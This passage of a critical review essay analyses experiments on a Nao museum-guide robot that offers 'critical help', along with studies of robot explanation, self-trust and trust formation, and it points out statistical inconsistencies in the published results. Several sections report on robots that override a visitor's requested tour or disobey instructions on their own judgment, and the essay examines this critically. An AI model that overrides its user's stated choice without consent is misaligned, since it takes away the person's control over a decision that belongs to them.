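Critical help may have a modest benefit in either order, even though the benefit was visible only when critical help came first. Visitors may have enjoyed the first tour more, whichever it was, because the robot was still new to them or because they were tired by the second. This would add to the advantage of critical help for people who got it first, and cancel it for people who got literal help first.

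Alternatively, the order may have changed how visitors judged the second tour. People who started with a mixture of highly relevant works could have found a tour of a single period dull by comparison, while people who started with a single period had no complaints about it. The critical-first group should then have given lower ratings overall, but the two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.91). This somewhat favours the first explanation, though a comparison between two groups of about 42 people could easily miss a small difference. Comparing only the first tours, which visitors rated before seeing another, would be a further check, but Cantucci and colleagues do not report that comparison.

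The simulated noise may also partly explain why visitors preferred the critical tours. The robot took crowding into account when it gave critical help, but apparently not when it gave literal help, so the literal tours may have had more spoiled images and more noise over Nao's voice. Neither paper reports how much noise visitors encountered on each kind of tour.

Avoiding crowds is useful, and a robot in a busy museum should probably do it, but visitors who like a tour for that reason don't necessarily like a robot to add periods they didn't ask for. The robot also didn't have to infer a hidden wish to avoid crowds, because it had asked visitors how much crowding they could tolerate. A third tour, with works only from the favourite period but chosen to avoid the crowds, would help to separate the effect of avoiding crowds from the effect of mixing periods. If visitors liked it as much as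 the critical tour, the mixture of periods would have contributed little.

The statistical model has a smaller problem. It estimates the effect of critical help on tour satisfaction while holding satisfaction with the robot's choice constant. But critical help lowered satisfaction with the choice, and visitors who were less happy with the choice tended to rate the tour lower, so the estimate leaves out part of the negative effect of critical help. The unadjusted averages still rise from 3.17 to 3.52, so the gain is not just a product of the adjustment, but the published p-value is not for that difference.

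In *Redefining User Expectations*, Cantucci, Falcone and Marini take the gain as initial confirmation that robots should be able to represent the minds of their users. The experiment compared two ways of choosing artworks and didn't test that claim, because an ordinary recommendation program given the same relevance ratings and the visitor's stated tolerance for crowding might have chosen the same tours.

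### Why visitors liked the choice less

The lower rating for the robot's choice did not depend significantly on the order of the tours (p = 0.242), so in that respect it is the more solid of the two findings. But the wording of the question favoured literal help. Visitors rated their satisfaction with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed" at the beginning, and literal help matches those habits by design because it uses only works from the favourite period. A visitor who was delighted with the critical tour could still rate it lower on this question because it was further from what they had said they liked. The pilot's question had the same bias.

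The draft of *Redefining User Expectations* distinguished satisfaction with the tour from satisfaction with the robot's "performance". One reviewer asked how the two differed, since the tour is a result of that performance. Cantucci, Falcone and Marini agreed that the term was misleading and changed it to "behaviour", explaining that visitors were judging how the robot had handled the delegated task, regardless of the outcome. This distinction is useful, and close to the one Falcone and Castelfranchi draw between conflicts over the outcome and conflicts over the helper's right to act. But the new name did not change the question visitors had already answered, which did not cover whether the robot had a right to change the plan or whether its decision was reasonable.

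Another reviewer wanted a clearer explanation of why satisfaction with the robot fell. The paragraph added in response is mostly about how robots might disappoint people by adapting to something other than the user's needs, such as the physical resources available. This does not answer the reviewer, because Nao was supposed to adapt to the visitor's needs.

Elsewhere in the discussion, the paper attributes the fall to misunderstandings, doubts, susceptibility and refusals, the four kinds of conflict from Cantucci and Falcone's 2023 workshop paper. "Susceptibility" means that the user finds the robot's behaviour unacceptable. Some visitors may well have felt this way, but none of the three published questions covers it. A visitor who resented the robot's initiative could have given the same rating as one who only noticed that the tour contained less Impressionism.

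The gap in satisfaction with the choice was also much smaller than in the pilot, 0.34 points compared with 1.36. This may be because people object less when the robot keeps part of what they asked for, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. A more direct test would have been to ask the 84 visitors, who had just taken both tours, which they would choose if they came back and whether they would let the robot decide again.

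## Explanation, competence and trust

Nao can tell visitors why it chose their tour, but in both museum experiments it did so only after they had rated its choice. The ratings therefore show how people react to an unexplained change. Cantucci and Falcone expect people to accept critical help more readily once they hear the reason, but they have published very little evidence for this. Their best evidence on trust comes from a later online experiment on other qualities of the robot, in which finishing the job mattered most.

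### How the robot explains a choice

The explanation comes from a log. While the robot decides how to carry out a request, it records the beliefs and goals it uses. It then turns this record into a short speech that covers, in order:

1. the task the visitor delegated
2. the beliefs about the visitor that affected the choice, such as their favourite and disliked periods
3. any active goals it attributed to the visitor
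4. its disposition, literal or over
5. the criteria that led to the final choice.

The robot gives this speech even when it has done exactly what the visitor asked. In the Cubism example, it says that it weighs the visitor's goals against the curators' and then goes through the steps that led it to Expressionism.

Cantucci and Falcone think the belief–desire–intention model makes such explanations easy to understand, because people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and goals. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that explanations from a language model can be convincing but misleading, partly because they may not reflect the system's actual reasoning. Nao's explanation, by contrast, comes from a log, so it should reflect the robot's reasoning if the log is accurate.

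An accurate explanation can still reveal a bad reason. When the robot finds no good alternative using the tour-selection rule, it picks a tour at random, and the honest explanation is that it did so.

### Whether explanations can prevent conflict

Cantucci and Falcone argue that explaining the plan reduces collaborative conflicts (clashes caused by a helper's initiative), because intelligent help can look disordered or random without an explanation. The visitor in a wheelchair who finds the rooms in an unexpected order might think the robot has made a mistake until it mentions the queue. An explanation can also settle doubts about whether the new plan will work.

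An explanation does less for a visitor who understands the reason but still thinks the choice was theirs to make. It could even start a conflict. Someone who learns that the curators' rating ruled out Cubism may suspect that the robot is working for the museum, which is one of the conflicts Cantucci and Falcone list. The visitor is better off knowing the reason, even if it makes them less satisfied, so a rise in satisfaction is not a good test of whether an explanation has worked.

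An explanation after the visit cannot serve as consent, because the visitor can no longer refuse the tour. At most, a visitor who has heard the robot's reasons could decide to let it choose again, which would give it something like the entitlement that Falcone and Castelfranchi described in 1999. *Redefining User Expectations* suggests a more direct remedy, in which the robot evaluates the risk of conflict before it takes an initiative. The pilot's tour-selection rule does not include this step.

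### The pilot's evidence on explanation

After the explanation, Nao asked all 26 participants in the pilot whether they wanted to answer the survey again. Only six did.

| Help | Requested tour | Recommended tour | Satisfaction before and after | Surprise before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 16th-century Italian painting | The same | 5, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Literal | 16th-century Italian painting | The same, in more detail | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
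| Literal | 18th-century painting | The same, in less detail | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Critical | Baroque | Caravaggio | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Critical | Impressionism | Expressionism | 1, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Critical | Cubism | Surrealism | 3, 4 | 3, 5 |

None of the three people who had literal help changed their satisfaction rating, though two had already given the highest possible one. Of the three who had critical help, two became more satisfied and one did not change.

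This is very weak evidence. People chose whether to answer again, and those the explanation had persuaded had more reason to. They gave their new ratings aloud to the robot that had just justified itself, so some may have answered out of politeness. Nobody answered twice without hearing an explanation, so there is no way to tell how much ratings change when people simply reconsider.

The odder of the two increases came from participant 21, whose published explanation justifies Expressionism, although the results tables record Surrealism. Unless one of these is a mistake, the participant became more satisfied after hearing an explanation for a tour they had not taken.

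Cantucci and Falcone conclude that satisfaction would have been higher if everyone had answered again. Nothing in the data supports this, because the other 20 people might have kept or lowered their ratings. If the other 12 people who had critical help had kept their ratings, the group's average would have risen only from 3.00 to 3.27, far below the 4.36 for literal help.

The experiment with 84 visitors should have been a better test, since it also collected data on explanation and the robot's trustworthiness. *Redefining User Expectations* left both out, on the grounds that they belong to a different literature and would have overloaded the paper. In their July 2024 workshop paper, Cantucci and colleagues still left the effect of explanations to a future study, which they do not appear to have published since.

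### The robot's assessment of its own skills

Explaining a choice does not help much if the robot has misread the visitor. Cantucci and Falcone's 2020 architecture therefore has the robot evaluate how trustworthy its own profiling skills are and use the result when choosing a level of help. This applies the 2001 theory, in which a helper's self-confidence affects how much discretion it takes.

Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021), in *Robot's Self-Trust as Precondition for being a Good Collaborator*, called this evaluation self-trust and tested it in a simulation. The robot learned how far it could rely on its ability to perceive and model the user while that ability gradually got worse. The experiment was meant to show that a robot with this self-knowledge can keep users satisfied even as its skills degrade. The first of a series of experiments in a 2022 journal paper by Cantucci and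 colleagues seems to be the same one.

The idea is sensible, because a guide robot whose speech recognition is failing should stay close to the request, or check that it heard correctly, before it sends anyone to a different tour. But in a simulation the designers define the satisfaction score, so a high score shows that the mechanism works under their assumptions about users, not that people would be satisfied. The museum pilot did not test the mechanism, because the pilot's rule assumes the visitor's profile is correct.

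Self-trust also covers only some of the possible errors, because replacing a visitor's tour can be the wrong decision even when the robot has good reason to rely on its profile of that visitor.

### The tower experiment

The group's largest study of trust is an online experiment with 373 people, reported in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2025). The researchers distinguish cognitive trust, a judgement that the robot is capable and reliable, from affective trust, which rests on feelings towards it. They also asked participants how much of a new task they would hand over to the robot, which corresponds to the decision to rely in Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory.

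In July 2024, a market research firm recruited 500 Italian speakers, balanced by gender, age, region and education. The researchers excluded 127 of them for answering too quickly or failing an attention check.

Each participant chose one of two towers, made of four coloured cubes and cylinders, and told Nao which piece to move. Each instruction started a video in which Nao announced what it was going to do and pressed a button on a console, after which the piece moved on the participant's screen. There were eight versions of the robot, combining two levels of each of three features:

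- **Competence:** Nao either completed the tower or failed to.
- **Autonomy:** Nao either moved only the piece the participant named (literal help) or also moved the next one without being told (over-help).
- **Personality:** The agreeable Nao stood up, gestured, made eye contact and said things like "It's great working together!" The disagreeable one stayed seated, spoke more slowly and quietly, and complained that moving the pieces was boring.

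Afterwards, participants rated four items for each kind of trust on a scale from 1 to 6. For building another tower, they also chose one of five levels of control over the robot, from letting it work alone to directing every piece.

Competence had by far the largest effect on cognitive trust, which averaged 4.61 when the robot completed the tower and 2.96 when it failed (d = 1.72). This is partly true by definition, because one of the four items measuring cognitive trust is the robot's competence, which people will naturally rate low after watching it fail. The effect on delegation is more informative. Willingness to delegate averaged 3.91 out of 5 after a success and 2.64 after a failure (d = 0.88).

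Autonomy alone had no significant effect on either kind of trust or on delegation. It did raise cognitive trust in a competent robot, from 4.45 to 4.77 (d = 0.29), but not in an incompetent one. The published p-value for this increase is below 0.001, but the size of the gap and the reported standard errors imply a value closer to 0.03. But the scale may understate the benefit of autonomy, because it also includes an item on adherence to instructions, on which a robot that moves an extra piece could lose points.

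Personality mainly influenced affective trust, which averaged 4.01 for the agreeable robot and 2.95 for the disagreeable one. Competence also raised affective trust, from 3.10 to 3.86. In an experiment by Manor, Parush and Erel, by contrast, a robot's competence affected cognitive trust but not affective trust. The items used to measure affective trust may explain some of the difference. Cantucci and colleagues count "synergy" as a sign of affective trust, and people are unlikely to feel much synergy with a robot that can't build the tower.

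Competence increased cognitive trust, and people with more cognitive trust were more willing to delegate. Affective trust did not significantly predict delegation. The statistical model relating these measures explains only 18% of the variation in delegation. People reported their trust and their willingness to delegate in the same sitting, after the robot had succeeded or failed, so cognitive trust might lead people to delegate, or both answers might reflect the same impression of the robot.

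### Mistakes in the published results

Three parts of the paper contradict one another, and each affects how to read the findings.

The paper describes the delegation scale as running from 1 for a fully autonomous robot to 5 for a fully controlled one. On that scale, the scores would mean that people wanted more control over the robot that had succeeded. But the paper treats high scores as more delegation, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale before the analysis without mentioning it.

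Autonomy probably also raised affective trust in the disagreeable robot, from 2.77 to 3.13, as the paper's text states, although the labels on these averages assign the higher one to literal help. The paper reports a significant interaction between autonomy and personality (χ² = 4.53). The averages as labelled would give a χ² of only about 1.3, but swapping the two labels for the disagreeable robot gives 4.5.

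The third problem concerns delegation to the disagreeable robot. Cantucci and colleagues write that neither autonomy nor competence influenced it, but their own averages contradict this:

| Robot | Completed the tower | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, over-help | 4.15 | 2.16 |
| Agreeable, literal help | 3.27 | 3.03 |
| Disagreeable, over-help | 4.12 | 2.76 |
| Disagreeable, literal help | 4.10 | 2.25 |

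Competence made a difference of 1.36 points for the disagreeable robot that gave over-help and 1.85 points for the disagreeable robot that gave literal help. It made almost no difference for the agreeable robot that gave literal help, doing only as it was told. The paper claims that people were more controlling with the disagreeable robot, but on average they delegated slightly more to it than to the agreeable one (3.31 versus 3.15).

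The three-way pattern in the table is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but it is hard to see why people would delegate less to a polite, obedient and successful robot than to a rude one. A replication would be wise before anyone designs robots around this pattern. The main effect of competence is much larger and does not depend on these details, except that the delegation result requires the reversed scale.

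### Trust in a robot that departs from the request

The bigger limitation for Falcone and Cantucci's theory is that the experiment tested autonomy only as over-help. The participant had already chosen the tower, and the autonomous robot only went ahead with the next piece. It never switched to a different tower on the grounds that it would suit the participant better. The experiment therefore shows that people trust a competent robot a little more when it anticipates the next step, but not how they would feel about one that changes the plan. It also took place entirely through videos, with nothing at stake, and measured "trust behaviour" by what people said they would do.

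*The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) came closer to critical help. In its four online experiments, people played a game in which they told a robot avatar which box to collect. Each box was worth points, and some robots could disobey. In a trust game played afterwards, people generally showed more trust in robots that had disobeyed to get them a better outcome than in robots that had disobeyed without changing the outcome. The exception was a robot that did not reliably avoid losses. Trust was unrelated to how much control people felt they had.

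This supports the claim that unexpected behaviour can make a robot more trusted. But points make it obvious which box is better, and both the player and the robot know that the player wants points. A museum visitor who asked for Cubism and got Expressionism has no score to check. The robots that disobeyed helpfully also divided people, with ratings of their cooperativeness clustering around two values. An average can hide such a split, so a museum that adopted critical help because its average rating was good might still annoy a large group of visitors.

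Whether a robot seems autonomous appears to matter less. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2026) varied how autonomous people perceived a Pepper robot to be. This affected how sincere participants thought the robot was, but no other dimension of trust. Participants' existing attitudes towards robots were associated with how much they trusted it. In the tower experiment, people with more positive attitudes also reported more trust of both kinds, but they did not delegate significantly more. Neither the pilot nor the published analysis of the 84 visitors accounted for these attitudes.

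### Trust without trustworthiness

All these experiments measure how much people trust robots, not whether robots deserve that trust. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that at present they can't deserve it. People perceive and treat social robots as trustworthy, and can develop something like the trust they have in other people, but the robots seem to lack the properties that would make them capable of being trustworthy, or even untrustworthy. The paper concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, because the robots could cause harm and it may be unclear who is responsible for repairing it.

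Cantucci and Falcone can answer part of this objection. They define trustworthiness by ability and willingness, and a robot can plainly have ability. Willingness is harder to establish, because their robot adopts the user's goal in the sense that its program stores the goal and selects plans to achieve it. That may be enough for relying on a museum guide, much as people rely on a good map, but it is very different from caring about the visitor or being answerable to them. If trustworthiness requires either, the objection stands.

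The tower experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people's willingness to delegate followed their judgement of the robot's ability and not their feelings about it. But it also gives cause for concern, because a friendlier manner raised affective trust by more than a point without making the robot any better at building towers. The participants could also see on the screen whether the tower was right, whereas a museum visitor never sees the tour they missed and so can't easily judge whether the robot chose well. A friendly manner could therefore influence the visitor more.

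Mazzola and colleagues propose to close the gap between trust and trustworthiness with "justified trust", meaning confidence in a robot whose abilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. They think such a robot must understand people and be understandable to them, and they warn that social skill without transparency can lead to blind trust. Cantucci and Falcone's architecture addresses the first requirement with its model of the user and the second with its explanations. After a bad recommendation, the log could also show whether the error came from a false belief about the visitor or from a curator's rating, but not whether the museum, the curator or the programmer should be held responsible.
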